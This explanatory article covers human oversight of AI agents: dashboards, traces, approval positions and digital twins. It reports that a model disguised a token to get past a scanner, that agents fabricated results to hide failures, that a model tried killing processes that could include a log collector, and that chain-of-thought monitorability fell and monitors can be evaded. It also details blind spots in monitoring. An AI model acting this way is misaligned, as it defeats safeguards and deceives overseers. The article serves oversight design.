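# Human oversight of deployed AI agents: dashboards, digital twins and intervention points

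## What does it mean to oversee an AI agent at work?

Human oversight of an AI agent means watching the agent while it carries out a task, judging what its actions will cause, and stopping or correcting it where necessary. Companies now connect language models to their own software so the models can run commands, change records, send messages and, in some cases, operate machinery. An agent's mistake can therefore take effect at once, while a chatbot's usually does harm only when a person acts on it. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists and lawyers, defines oversight as a human activity of monitoring and intervening, typically while the system runs, to reduce risk sufficiently. This definition leaves open, among other things, where the person is positioned and what they can see from there.

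### The agent, its harness and its tools

According to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, an agent is an AI model that directs its own process and tool use, whereas an ordinary program follows a fixed script. The agent works in a loop, planning a step, acting, observing the result and adjusting, until it finishes or needs input from a person.

The model can do none of this alone, because it only takes in text and puts out text. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, does the rest. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a description of the available tools, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to act. A call to Codex's shell tool,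 for instance, specifies a command, the folder to run it in and a time limit. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model replies without a tool call. Bolin notes that a single request could set off hundreds of calls.

This design helps oversight because the model's text does nothing until the harness carries it out. The harness can refuse a call, delay it, log it or hold it for a person. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, describe a division of labour in which the model proposes, the harness mediates and the environment changes. They treat an agent as a configured system of model, harness, environment and the person or institution that delegates authority to it. Separating these parts matters because they vary independently. For example, a company can give very broad credentials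 to a weak model or withhold all authority to act from a strong one.

However, Bolin explains that in Codex, the sandbox (a restriction on the files and network addresses that a command can reach) covers only the built-in shell tool. Tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. So the harness may control whether a request goes out but not what the receiving system does with it.

An agent's trajectory is the full sequence of steps it takes in one task, and a trace is the time-stamped log of those steps. Engineers often use the two words interchangeably, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* does, but the distinction matters because a log can leave things out. The guide also distinguishes the record from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. For example, a flight-booking agent may end its run by reporting that it has booked the flight, but the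 outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

### Forty storage volumes

In an invented example, a company rents storage from a cloud provider and keeps a test environment separate from production, the systems that its customers and its accounts depend on. An engineer tells an operations agent to delete unused storage from the test environment. In its first tool call, the agent requests a list of all volumes (virtual disks) in that environment that no machine currently has mounted. The list has 40 entries.

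The agent's next step is to issue delete calls for 40 volumes. Thirty-nine are leftovers, but the production billing job mounts the other, volume 31, every night to process the day's invoices, then releases it. Somebody put volume 31 in the test environment years ago and nobody moved it. At three in the afternoon, when the job isn't using it, it looks exactly like the other 39.

A well-meaning and reasonably capable model could make this mistake. The instruction is sensible, the list is accurate, and the agent has permission to delete what is on it. But a volume that is not mounted now may still be needed, as one of the 40 is. A more careful agent would check when each volume was last used, but the engineer cannot know beforehand that it will.

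### Observing, predicting and intervening

To save volume 31, the engineer has to observe that the agent is about to delete it, predict that the deletion will break tonight's billing run, and intervene before the call goes through.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar cycle with four stages: monitor, assess risk, decide and intervene. The last two can be treated as one here, because a decision to stop an agent has no effect until someone stops it. The paper's worked example is a hospital AI that reads head scans. Dashboards summarise trends for the people who monitor the AI, and simulation tools help them assess what its errors would do across more cases.

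The same division applies to agents. People use a monitoring dashboard, a display that software generates from the trace, to observe the agent. To predict the effects of an action, they can use a digital twin, a replica of a production system that is kept up to date with data from the original. For example, someone can run the 40 deletions in the twin first to see whether the billing job still works. An intervention point, used for the last task, is any moment or mechanism that lets a person approve, change, pause, stop or undo the agent's work.

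These tools cannot replace one another. A dashboard listing 40 delete calls doesn't show whether they affect billing unless somebody has added information about which jobs use which volumes. A correct prediction from the twin is of little use if it arrives after the deletion. The usefulness of a stop button depends on what the person beside it knows, which is why Zhu and Cai warn against taking an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

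Gaube and colleagues break the tasks down further. To monitor successfully, the overseer must have the relevant information available, notice it and interpret it correctly. In the storage case, the mount history of volume 31 may not be on the screen, and if it is, it takes up one row of 40. An engineer who does notice a nightly mount at 2 a.m. still has to realise that it comes from the billing job and not from a forgotten backup script. To intervene, the overseer needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an action that is feasible in the circumstances. An engineer who observes and predicts correctly can still lose the data if they don't have permission to halt the agent.

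Effective oversight also depends on the overseer's willingness to do it, which is easy to overlook. Sarah Sterz and Markus Langer, in a talk summarised by Langer and colleagues, list fitting intentions as a requirement, along with control and access to information. Gaube and colleagues point out that productivity targets can reward people for accepting an AI system's output quickly. For example, an engineer whose manager counts closed tickets has a reason not to look at row 31.

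### In the loop, on the loop, and after the fact

How much the engineer knows, and how long they have to act on it, depends on their position relative to the agent. The usual terms for that position, "in the loop" and "on the loop", are spatial and rather vague. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines them causally, by what happens if the person does nothing. With a human in the loop, the process produces no result without their contribution. With a human on the loop, the process runs by default, and the person can prevent, modify or override what it does.

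Baum and Laux apply the test to an older scale of automation, on which a computer that acts if a person approves is one level below a computer that gives the person a limited time to veto. They argue that the difference between these levels is one of kind, not just another increment of machine authority as the scale presents it. The storage case supports this. If the engineer goes to lunch, all 40 volumes survive under an approval rule but none do under a veto rule.

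Another position is review after the fact, in which a person reads the logs daily or weekly and corrects what the agent will do in future. Baum and Laux class this as an asynchronous form of being on the loop, and *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study of an AI system under periodic review, classifies its own set-up the same way. For volume 31, the positions compare as follows.

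| Position | If the person does nothing | What the person has to go on | Time to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | The volume stays | The proposed delete call and whatever the harness displays beside it, but no results | As long as they like, while the agent waits |
| On the loop | The agent deletes the volume | The calls so far, with their results, as they arrive | The gap between the call appearing and the call running, possibly under a second |
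| Review after the fact | The volume is already gone | The full trace and the real outcome, including the failed billing run | Hours or days, for repair and prevention only |

People who can still prevent an agent's mistake know less about it than those who review it afterward. The approver has to guess whether a deletion is wrong, and by the time the reviewer knows the following morning, it is too late to prevent it. The approver has unlimited time to decide but doesn't always use it, since people who answer many such requests stop paying close attention. A watcher on the loop may face an agent that acts faster than anyone can read.

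Oversight comes "after" an action only if the action has already taken effect, however much time has passed. If the harness holds the 40 deletions until somebody has reviewed the batch the next morning, Baum and Laux would still call that synchronous oversight, with a delay.

An approval gate can also come too early. In Plan Mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent, the user reviews and approves a whole plan before the agent acts, and can still interrupt later. Anthropic's rationale is that repeated prompts for single actions cause friction and users sometimes tune them out. This is a sensible trade-off for many tasks, but for the storage job the plan might read "list the volumes that no machine has mounted, then delete them". The engineer would approve that plan before the list exists, without seeing any mention of volume 31.

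People can also exercise oversight before the agent starts. For example, somebody could write a rule into the harness that blocks deletion of any volume that a machine has mounted in the past 30 days, which would protect volume 31 with nobody watching. Baum and Laux call this anticipatory involvement and treat it as a different kind of control, in which the person judges whether the space of permitted decisions is narrow enough rather than whether a given decision was acceptable. They suggest that this may stay workable for agents that are too fast and operate at too large a scale for the other arrangements. However, someone has to think of rules like the 30-day one in advance.

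Researchers disagree about whether an approver is an overseer. Baum and Laux define oversight as corrective and as coming from outside the process, so a person who must click "approve" for the agent to continue is part of the process, and one who clicks without judgment is not overseeing anything. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, use the word more broadly and treat the human in the loop as a common form of oversight. The disagreement is partly about terminology and partly about independence. The engineer who set the storage task wants it done and also checks it, a dual role that Mitchell and colleagues regard as typical of agent use. Baum and Laux do not think this conflict can be removed where no second person is available for the front line, so they propose compensating for it with an independent reviewer further up who looks at patterns across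 many tasks.

### Why testing before release does not settle the matter

Mitchell and colleagues give two reasons why a company can't just test an agent thoroughly and then leave it unsupervised. Developers build agents to work flexibly across many uses without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list every sequence of actions or every failure in advance. Testing behaviour over many steps also costs substantially more than testing single answers, so most of the companies that would need reliable coverage can't afford it.

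An agent with 20 tools that takes ten steps has 20¹⁰ possible sequences of tool calls, about ten trillion, even without varying the arguments. This overstates the problem, since no agent would produce most of those sequences. But it also leaves out differences in the environment, which cause the storage agent's mistake. The same delete call is right for 39 volumes and wrong for one because of a fact about this company's billing. The agent's developer could not have written that fact into a test, and the company could have done so only if somebody there already knew about volume 31, in which case they would presumably have moved it.

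Results also vary from run to run. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts at a task will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³). One successful test run is therefore weak evidence that the hundredth run in use will succeed. Within a run, an early mistake can also affect later steps.

In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI reports that limited internal use of a model for long tasks revealed failures that its existing evaluations had not captured, and concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. It adds that steps which look acceptable one at a time can lead to an outcome that nobody would approve. OpenAI is describing its own product and also arguing for its policy of releasing models gradually, but its admission that its tests missed failures is still fairly good evidence that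 testing is incomplete.

Mitchell and colleagues conclude from the limits of testing that people must supervise agents more closely while they run. They seem right that some of the checking has to happen during use. It is less clear whether a person should do all of it, because a fixed rule or a second program can also check a call before the harness runs it.

Testing is still useful alongside oversight. OpenAI built new evaluations from failures it had observed, and Anthropic advises teams to start with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. After a lost billing run, the storage company can add a test environment in which a nightly job uses a volume that looks idle, and check every later version of the agent against it. The test will catch a repeat of that mistake, but if it covers only nightly use, it won't catch the same mistake with a volume that a job mounts once a quarter.

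## What can a person see on a monitoring dashboard?

The operator of an AI agent mostly watches records of what the agent has done. The harness writes an entry each time it queries the model or runs a tool, monitoring software collects the entries, and a dashboard turns them into lists, charts and alerts. Each stage drops some information, so what a person can notice depends a good deal on settings engineers chose before the agent started.

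### From a tool call to an entry in a trace

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that maintains a common format for monitoring data from ordinary software. The format's basic unit is the span, which records one operation's name, start time and duration, along with a set of labelled fields. One span can contain others, as when a web request sets off several database queries. Spans that share an identifier form a trace.

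In April 2024 the project set up a group to extend the format to language models. *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026), a guide from the database vendor Greptime, explains that the fields for web requests had no place for prompts, tool calls or tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write, and that providers bill for). OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* sets out the extended format, in which an `invoke_agent` span covers one run of an agent. Inside it, each `chat` span covers one query to the model and each `execute_tool` span covers one tool call.

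The format is not finished. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved these definitions to a separate repository in June 2026, and that on August 21 they still had "Development" status and no official release. Some field names have also changed. For example, OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, the older list of names, gives `gen_ai.provider.name` as the replacement for `gen_ai.system`. Existing monitoring code is supposed to keep using the old version until someone opts in to the new one. A company that runs both could easily have a chart that filters on the new name and omits, without warning, agents that still use the old one.

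For the storage clean-up, a shortened trace might look like this. The times and token counts are invented.

```
15:00:00.0  invoke_agent storage-cleanup    23.0 s
15:00:00.0    chat                           2.1 s   1,210 tokens in, 48 out
15:00:02.1    execute_tool list_volumes      0.8 s
                arguments: environment=test, mounted=false
                result: 40 volumes, vol-01 to vol-40
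15:00:02.9    chat                           6.4 s   3,650 tokens in, 1,920 out
15:00:09.3    execute_tool delete_volume     0.3 s
                arguments: vol-01    result: deleted
              (29 more deletions, vol-02 to vol-30)
15:00:18.3    execute_tool delete_volume     0.3 s
                arguments: vol-31    result: deleted
              (9 more deletions, vol-32 to vol-40)
15:00:21.3    chat                           1.7 s   7,090 tokens in, 55 out
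```

A default installation would leave out the lines for arguments and results. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* makes both fields opt-in because they may hold sensitive information. It also advises against capturing instructions, inputs and outputs by default, since they are large and expensive to store as well as potentially sensitive. These are good reasons, but an operator using the default settings would see 40 entries called `execute_tool delete_volume` and could not tell which volumes the agent had deleted.

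A company that wants to record the content can write it onto the spans, or keep it in a separate store and put a reference on each span. OpenTelemetry considers the first option best suited to settings such as pre-production. The separate store allows stricter access controls, and OpenTelemetry recommends it for production systems with sensitive or bulky data. With a separate store, the person at the dashboard may need a second permission and 40 extra clicks to read what the agent did.

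With the content switched on, the operator can see that the agent listed the volumes once and deleted everything on the list. The trace contains no call between the listing and the first deletion that looks up when anything last used a volume, so the agent did not check. This is the most useful fact in the trace, but only someone who already knows that a check was needed will notice the missing call.

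Nothing in the trace links volume 31 to billing, because the agent never looked up the mount history. The trace also shows no sign of a problem, because OpenTelemetry's `error.type` field appears when an operation fails, and all 40 deletions succeeded.

A deletion also normally appears on the dashboard only after it has happened, because a span includes the operation's duration and monitoring software waits for the operation to end before sending it. An operator who saw the first deletion's entry arrive would have about nine seconds to work out that volume 31 was different and stop the run.

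### One session and a fleet

A dashboard can show a single run as a timeline only if it can identify which spans belong together. Honeycomb, a monitoring vendor, tells its customers to put a conversation identifier on every span and to give each agent in a group its own name. OpenTelemetry calls for the identifier only when it is available. Developers may have to add it by hand if their application manages its own conversation history, and a span without one may not appear in the session view.

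Nobody can read timelines for several hundred agents, so a fleet view adds up their spans. According to Greptime's guide, the most used measures are the duration of each operation and the number of tokens it consumed, which a company can break down by model and provider. The guide describes these two measures as enough to answer most operational questions, such as which model costs the most and where the delays are. Neither measures whether an agent did the right thing. The storage run would add 23 seconds, some 14,000 tokens and no errors to the totals, about the same as a correct clean-up.

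Averages and percentiles also hide detail about individual sessions. Greptime's sample chart plots the 95th percentile of token use over five-minute windows. That figure doesn't depend on how extreme the top 5% of values are, so one very strange session among several hundred would barely move the line.

Dashboards may also display a quality score. OpenTelemetry has a standard entry for one, with a number, a label and an explanation. Wang stresses that the format only records the score, which another program has to produce. A relevance score of 0.92 is a high rating from a rule or another model, and its reliability depends on that rule or model.

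In a large fleet, alerts largely determine which sessions a person opens. Suppose a company's agents carry out 30 legitimate clean-ups a week, each deleting between 20 and 45 volumes. If the dashboard raises an alert at 50 deletions, the storage run triggers no alert. If the threshold is 20, the operator gets 31 alerts that week, and the one for the storage run looks like the other 30. No threshold on the count can separate them, because the problem was which volumes the run deleted. An alert for any deletion of a recently mounted volume would work, but the monitoring software would need the mount history, which is not in the agent's trace. A rule that counts deletions over five minutes may also fire long after a 23-second run has ended.

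Some companies keep only a sample of their traces to save money. OpenTelemetry lists the fields that should be present when a span opens, so that software can use them to decide whether to keep it. For a tool call, the only field listed is the type of operation. The call's result does not exist yet, so it can't affect the decision. If a company keeps one trace in ten at random, there is a 90% chance that the reviewer investigating the failed billing run has no trace to read.

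### Summaries written by a model

Long traces are tedious to read, so a dashboard can show a model-written summary above the trace. The simplest summary to use is often the agent's own closing message. In the storage case, that might be "Deleted 40 unused volumes from the test environment." The log supports all of this except the word "unused", which presents the agent's mistake as fact.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend comparing such summaries with the raw log of actions to find where the agent's account differs from what it did. They cite work in which agents concealed failures by supplying unsupported results or fabricating files. The comparison would expose a summary that listed 40 deletions when the agent had made only 35. But the storage summary would pass, since the log also contains 40 successful deletions and nothing about billing. Under Zhu and Cai's stricter test, people should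 be able to check success, compliance with policy and important side effects against evidence outside the model's own narrative, which here would mean looking at the billing system.

Mitchell and colleagues also worry about a potential feedback loop. Developers may train models on signals such as user approval, and tired users approve accounts that read smoothly. Over time, training could then favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, even if no developer intends it. They don't claim to have measured this in deployed agents, but the mechanism is plausible, and it would make summaries least reliable for the people who depend on them most.

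### Actions that leave no entry

A trace contains only the actions that pass through software set up to record them. Many companies route their model traffic through a gateway, a server between their applications and the model providers. Wang, whose employer TrueFoundry sells one, acknowledges that a gateway misses planning, retrieval and tool work inside the application, as well as any call that bypasses it. Recording in the harness captures some of what a gateway misses. However, applications often run tools directly from their own code, and where automatic methods miss a call, OpenTelemetry can only encourage developers to add the recording by hand.

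Even a recorded call may hide many actions. If the storage agent had written a short script to delete all 40 volumes and run it through a shell tool, the trace would contain one `execute_tool` entry instead of the 40 in the version above. With content capture off, the word "delete" might not appear anywhere in the trace.

Remote tools cause a related problem. Agents often reach them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside software. Greptime describes how the agent's side produces one trace and the tool server another, with nothing to link them. OpenTelemetry has since defined a way to pass the trace identifier across, which joins the two records if both sides implement it. In the storage company's case, the cloud provider would have to implement it too. The operator could then follow a delete request into the provider's system and see what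 happened there, but the trace still wouldn't show what the billing job would need at 2 a.m.

An agent can also start another agent. OpenAI replayed earlier tasks of its long-running internal model under new safeguards. The safeguards missed some low-severity actions, including one in which the model launched a nested Codex session from inside the task just to use a command-line tool. In such cases, the parent agent's trace may show a single command. The child agent's steps will appear beneath it only if the child's harness records them and receives the parent's trace identifier.

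Finally, the agent may be able to change the record. If the harness writes its log to a folder where the agent can also write, an agent with no bad intent can delete the evidence of its earlier actions by running a command that clears old files to free up space. In another of OpenAI's replayed tasks, the model found that every shell command was hanging and tried to kill every process it had permission to kill on that machine. The command timed out before it took effect. If it had worked, it could have stopped a log collector running there under the same permissions. The usual precaution is to send each entry immediately to a separate system for which the agent has no credentials. This protects entries already sent, but the agent still writes much of their content, including the stated reason for each action.

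### How far to believe the displayed reasoning

Some dashboards display the model's chain of thought, the text it produces as it works on a problem, before it answers or calls a tool. Other dashboards can't display this text. OpenTelemetry has a field for the number of tokens a model used for reasoning, but Wang notes that its conventions do not expose reasoning that the model's provider keeps hidden.

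The chain of thought, when an operator can read it, is sometimes the best evidence on the screen. OpenAI describes a task in which a scanner blocked its long-running model from using an authentication token, a credential for accessing another system. The model split the token into two fragments, disguised them and reassembled them when the program ran, so the whole token never passed through the scanner. A list of tool calls might have looked harmless, but the model wrote in its reasoning and in its comments to the user that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

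Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that an agent's stated reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions, so a person can't count on it to be accurate. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues co-wrote a paper in mid-2025 that called chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor agents.

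OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The model's system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models. In a passage reproduced in *Astra is hard to monitor*, the card defines this as a fall in how much incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour the chain of thought contains. OpenAI tested monitorability both when it left the model's signals alone and when it tried to make the model evade monitoring.

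OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds some reassurance. It found no sign of messages hidden inside innocent-looking reasoning, and its tests suggest that Astra is less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions. It also concludes that models of this class could evade OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions, but says that this finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade them. Those tests are therefore mainly evidence of what Astra can do when asked, and much weaker evidence of what it tends to do. The caveat doesn't obviously cover the broader decrease, which the overview attributes to OpenAI's standard evaluations. OpenAI had little to gain by publishing an unflattering result about its own flagship, which makes the result more credible.

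Forkast, a news site, reports from the system card that "controllability" of the chain of thought rose from 16.1% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% in Astra, and calls this an improvement. If the term means how well a model can shape its reasoning text on request, an overseer should see the rise as a setback, because text the model can shape this way is poorer evidence of how it reached a decision.

The cause is less clear. Forkast attributes this to a design in which the model does more of its computation internally, in repeated passes, and leaves a record that is harder to read. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) found several safety experts alarmed by the same reported design, mainly because other companies might copy it and extend it until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who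 now runs a forecasting organisation, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

A person who sees suspicious reasoning on the dashboard still has strong grounds to stop the agent, but clean-looking reasoning is weak evidence that an agent can be trusted. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 10 sessions out of 10,000. If the misbehavior is visible in the chain of thought in 8 of them, a careful reader misses 2. If it is visible in only 4, the reader misses 6, and those 6 look just like the thousands of sessions in which the agent did not misbehave.

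These tests concern misbehaviour that a model might conceal, but the storage agent is not hiding anything. Its reasoning might well include "these volumes are not mounted, so they are unused". That would help the engineer more than the closing summary, because it states the mistaken inference explicitly. The engineer would still have to read it in the six seconds or so before the deletions start, and know that it is wrong.

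### Showing the agent's work and supporting the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues think that recording more, with fuller traces, longer explanations and complete reasoning, is insufficient. They argue that in current designs agents surface "their own processing on their own terms", whereas oversight requires a design that starts from what the person needs to understand. They credit this point to an earlier paper by Samir Passi, one of Mitchell's co-authors, which they describe as arguing that the current approach to transparency in agentic systems is incompatible with effective oversight.

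A complete record of an agent's run mixes reasoning, plans, tool choices, arguments and messages between components. The record is dense and produced quickly, and some of the components change or disappear during the run. Even a simple question, such as why the agent changed its plan, can be practically impossible to answer from it. Adding an explanation can also create unwarranted trust in the agent, because people seldom work through every detail, the explanation may be wrong, and a plausible one can settle readers' opinions before they have judged for themselves.

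Mitchell and colleagues report a finding by Dhanorkar and colleagues that experienced developers overseeing coding agents take shortcuts, such as treating the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assuming that code is correct if it passes its unit tests. This suggests that developers with access to detailed output don't always read it closely. But the finding, as Mitchell and colleagues present it, doesn't measure what share of the faults in a trace those developers would find.

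Others argue that better tools will solve this problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, and the storage case suggests that they are right to. A screen could show the 40 volumes in a table, sorted by when a machine last mounted each one, with the name of the job that did so. Volume 31 would be at the top, mounted 13 hours ago by the billing job, and the next entry would be from last year. An engineer could find the mistake in seconds. The screen would show far less about the agent than the full trace does, and none of its reasoning, but it would add information about the company's own systems, organized around the question the engineer has to answer.

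Somebody would have to build that table for deletions and different ones for payments, emails and changes to customer records. An engineer on their two-hundredth table of the day may not look at the top row. Mitchell and colleagues' remaining objection is that even a good interface can't remove the fatigue of a long session or give overseers expertise they lack.

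## How does a digital twin show what an agent's action would do?

The table of mount histories helps the engineer only because somebody worked out in advance which fact matters when an agent deletes storage. A digital twin requires less foresight, because the harness carries out the deletions on a copy of the company's systems and the engineer looks at what breaks. Nobody has to suspect volume 31 beforehand, but the copy must include the billing job, and something must trigger that job.

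### What makes a replica a digital twin

Kritzinger and Karner (2018), in *Digital Twin in manufacturing*, reviewed the manufacturing literature and found no common understanding of the term "digital twin". They sorted published systems into digital models, digital shadows and digital twins, according to how closely each was integrated with the real system. With a digital model, people transfer data by hand in both directions. With a digital shadow, the real system updates the copy automatically, but changes to the copy don't automatically affect the real system. With a digital twin, data flows automatically both ways, so changing a setting in the copy also changes it on the machine. Kritzinger and Karner found little literature on full twins and more on models and shadows.

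By this standard, many replicas that help a person oversee an agent are shadows. If an engineer has to approve the deletions before they reach production, the return path isn't automatic, which is an advantage for oversight. Writers on AI agents mostly call both kinds twins. For predicting what an action will do, keeping the copy current with live data matters more than whether the return path is automatic.

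Several other ways to test an action lack that live data or don't run the action. The table compares them on the storage job.

| Method | Where its picture of the system comes from | What the engineer learns about deleting volume 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Static model | A diagram or file that somebody wrote earlier | Only what its author knew about billing |
| Staging environment | Test data, plus software that engineers update with each release | The delete call works, probably on different volumes |
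| Dry run | The production system, which checks the request and then stops | The volume exists, the agent may delete it, and no machine has it mounted |
| Tool simulated by a language model | The model's guess at how the real tool would reply | A plausible message confirming the deletion |
| Digital twin | Data that production systems send automatically | What happens to any job that the twin contains and runs |

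A language model's predictions can be far off even for simple physics. Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, compared a model's predictions for a small laboratory heater with the solution of the equations that describe it. From 3 to 30 seconds, the equations gave a temperature rise of about 0.5 degrees, while the model predicted 3.7. A model may be good enough to test whether an agent formats its tool calls correctly, but its replies are poor evidence of what those calls would do.

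### From proposal to execution

*From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (2026) lists what telecom operators need before they can accept automation by language models. The ability to propose a change must be separate from the authority to commit it. Software must be able to check the proposal against policies and safety rules, and operators must be able to monitor the result and recover if it goes wrong. A digital twin can test the proposal before it is committed. For the storage job, the cycle would run as follows.

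1. **Synchronise.** Software copies the current volumes, machines, permissions and scheduled jobs into the twin and notes the time.
2. **Propose.** The agent requests the 40 deletions. The harness holds them, so no call reaches the cloud provider.
3. **Run.** The harness sends the same 40 calls to the twin, which deletes its own copies of the volumes.
4. **Compare.** A program checks the result against limits that people set beforehand, for example that every scheduled job still finishes.
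5. **Show.** The engineer sees the predicted changes and any limit that the run broke.
6. **Execute, revise or reject.** The harness sends the calls to production, returns them to the agent with the reason for refusal, or drops them.

Someone must choose the limits before the comparison can be made. Electrical engineers already have numerical limits, such as the range within which a voltage must stay. A company's internal software seldom comes with an equivalent list, so somebody at the storage company would have to write the rule that "every scheduled job still finishes". That rule is at least much more general than one about volume 31.

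In the last step, the harness must send exactly the calls it tested. If the agent generates a new list of volumes after the engineer approves the result, the test provides no evidence about the new list. Production must also still be close to the state it was in when the software copied it.

### A snapshot misses the billing job and a replay finds it

Suppose the twin copies the storage system at three in the afternoon, runs the 40 deletions and checks the result immediately. All the calls succeed. Every running machine still has its disks, and no job has failed, because none was due in those few seconds. The snapshot marks volume 31 as unused. This repeats the agent's mistake, because both results are based on a single moment when billing was idle.

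A replay can show effects that appear only later. After the deletions, the software feeds the twin the previous 24 hours of recorded activity, in order. When the replay reaches 2 a.m., the billing job requests volume 31, the twin reports that no such volume exists, and the job stops. The software also replays the same 24 hours on a second copy from which it has deleted nothing, and there the billing job finishes. The second run helps the engineer distinguish the effects of the deletions from faults in the twin itself. If billing failed in both copies, the engineer would have no reason to blame the deletions.

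This twin could be as simple as a list of volumes and a log of mount requests, which would be enough to find a request for a volume that no longer exists. But it could not show whether the billing software would then retry, skip the day's invoices or charge some customers twice. To find that out, the company would need to run a copy of the billing software on realistic invoices, with its connections to banks and customers cut.

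Auge, Betts and colleagues (2026) describe this trade-off for computer networks in *Aether*. Mathematical models cover large networks at low to medium fidelity. Emulators, which can run the routers' own software, are more faithful but need far more computing power. A physical copy is the most faithful, but its cost limits how much and how often engineers can test. The storage company should probably start with the mount log, since that already reveals the error, and add the billing software only if it needs to know how bad the damage would be.

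### Tests on a production line and two heaters

*Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, Xia's 2026 doctoral thesis at the University of Stuttgart, gives the twin two roles. The first is representation, which describes the machinery in a form the agent can read. For example, when a sensor on the line switches a bit from 0 to 1, fixed rules can turn that into a text message that a workpiece has arrived at a particular holder. The second is service, a set of functions the agent can call, such as running a conveyor or reading a tag. Software checks the format of the agent's command, matches it to a function and passes it to the machine.

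Xia and colleagues built this on a laboratory production line with modules for transport, production, testing and storage. In one study, a manager agent turned a request in ordinary language into a plan, and operator agents turned each part of the plan into calls to the equipment. Across 50 tasks, 88% of the plans ran without error and did what the user had asked. The language model was OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which is several generations old.

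Another study tested single decisions by giving agents a sequence of events from the line and asking for the next command in each of 100 cases. GPT-4o, the best model without extra training, got 81% right. It made no errors on routine operations but got only 41% of exceptions right, such as missing parts and failed sensors. (The percentages imply about 32 exceptions.) In one case, a conveyor had failed to move forward and the correct response was to alert a supervisor. The agent instead generated a command to run the conveyor in reverse, explaining that this might clear a jam. Human raters gave that explanation 3 out of 5 for plausibility.

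Training on examples from the line raised GPT-4o's score to 100% and the scores of three of the other four models to between 95% and 97%. Xia cautions that this training changes how a model behaves on all inputs, so it is desirable only where engineers know well enough what inputs to expect.

In these two studies, the twin passed commands to the machinery without testing them first. The scores therefore measure how often an unchecked agent was right, and a simulation step would have to catch the remaining errors. Xia leaves combining simulation with formal checks on commands to future work. In a third study, agents adjusted a simulated mixing process by trial and error, but Xia evaluated this only qualitatively. People watched the production-line experiments throughout, and Xia concludes that this oversight is still needed.

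Vyas and Mercangöz, at Imperial College London, designed a loop that includes a simulation step. A monitoring agent detects when a plant leaves its normal range. An action agent proposes a correction, a simulator runs it, and a validator checks the outcome against the limits. If the proposal fails, another agent rewrites the prompt to explain what went wrong, and the action agent tries again. After a fixed number of failures, control is supposed to pass to a cautious fallback program or a human operator.

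They tested the loop first on an abstract puzzle. The agent received a map of the states a plant could be in and the permitted moves between them, and had to find a route from a fault back to normal operation. A checker followed the route and reported any move that the map did not allow. The abstract mentions 180 maps, but the results tables list ten sizes with 20 maps each. Averaged over those sizes, the results were:

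| Model | Valid route at the first attempt | Valid route within five retries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 84% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 53% | 61% |

With feedback, the two OpenAI models corrected all their errors, but the small Llama model improved much less. Vyas and Mercangöz report that its retries mostly repeated routes the checker had already rejected, even though the prompt told it to avoid them. A conventional search algorithm would solve all of these maps. The test is good evidence that a capable model can use precise error reports, but it involved no simulated plant, so it provides no evidence about a digital twin's accuracy.

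The second test used two small heaters, one of them cooled by a fan. The agent had to hold their average temperature at a target by choosing the power for each. Here the twin replaced the physical heaters, which made the experiment repeatable. The prompts asked the language model itself to predict temperatures 30 seconds ahead, and its predictions drifted by more than 3 degrees.

On the real heaters, the average temperature error was 1.03 degrees with GPT-3.5 and 0.76 with a standard industrial feedback controller. On the twin, the errors were 0.62 and 0.21. The paper's abstract overstates the result by calling the performance similar, since GPT-3.5's error on the twin was about three times the controller's. The model also took an average of 34 seconds to reach a decision on the real equipment, compared with 12 on the twin. The real heaters kept changing temperature during that time, so the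 readings no longer matched the expected values and the model needed more retries.

Neither test included the handover to a person, which is the part of the design that matters most for human oversight, so the results don't show how well it would work. When the retries ran out, the software instead kept the last route in the puzzle and applied the best available setting to the heaters.

### Power grids and telecom networks

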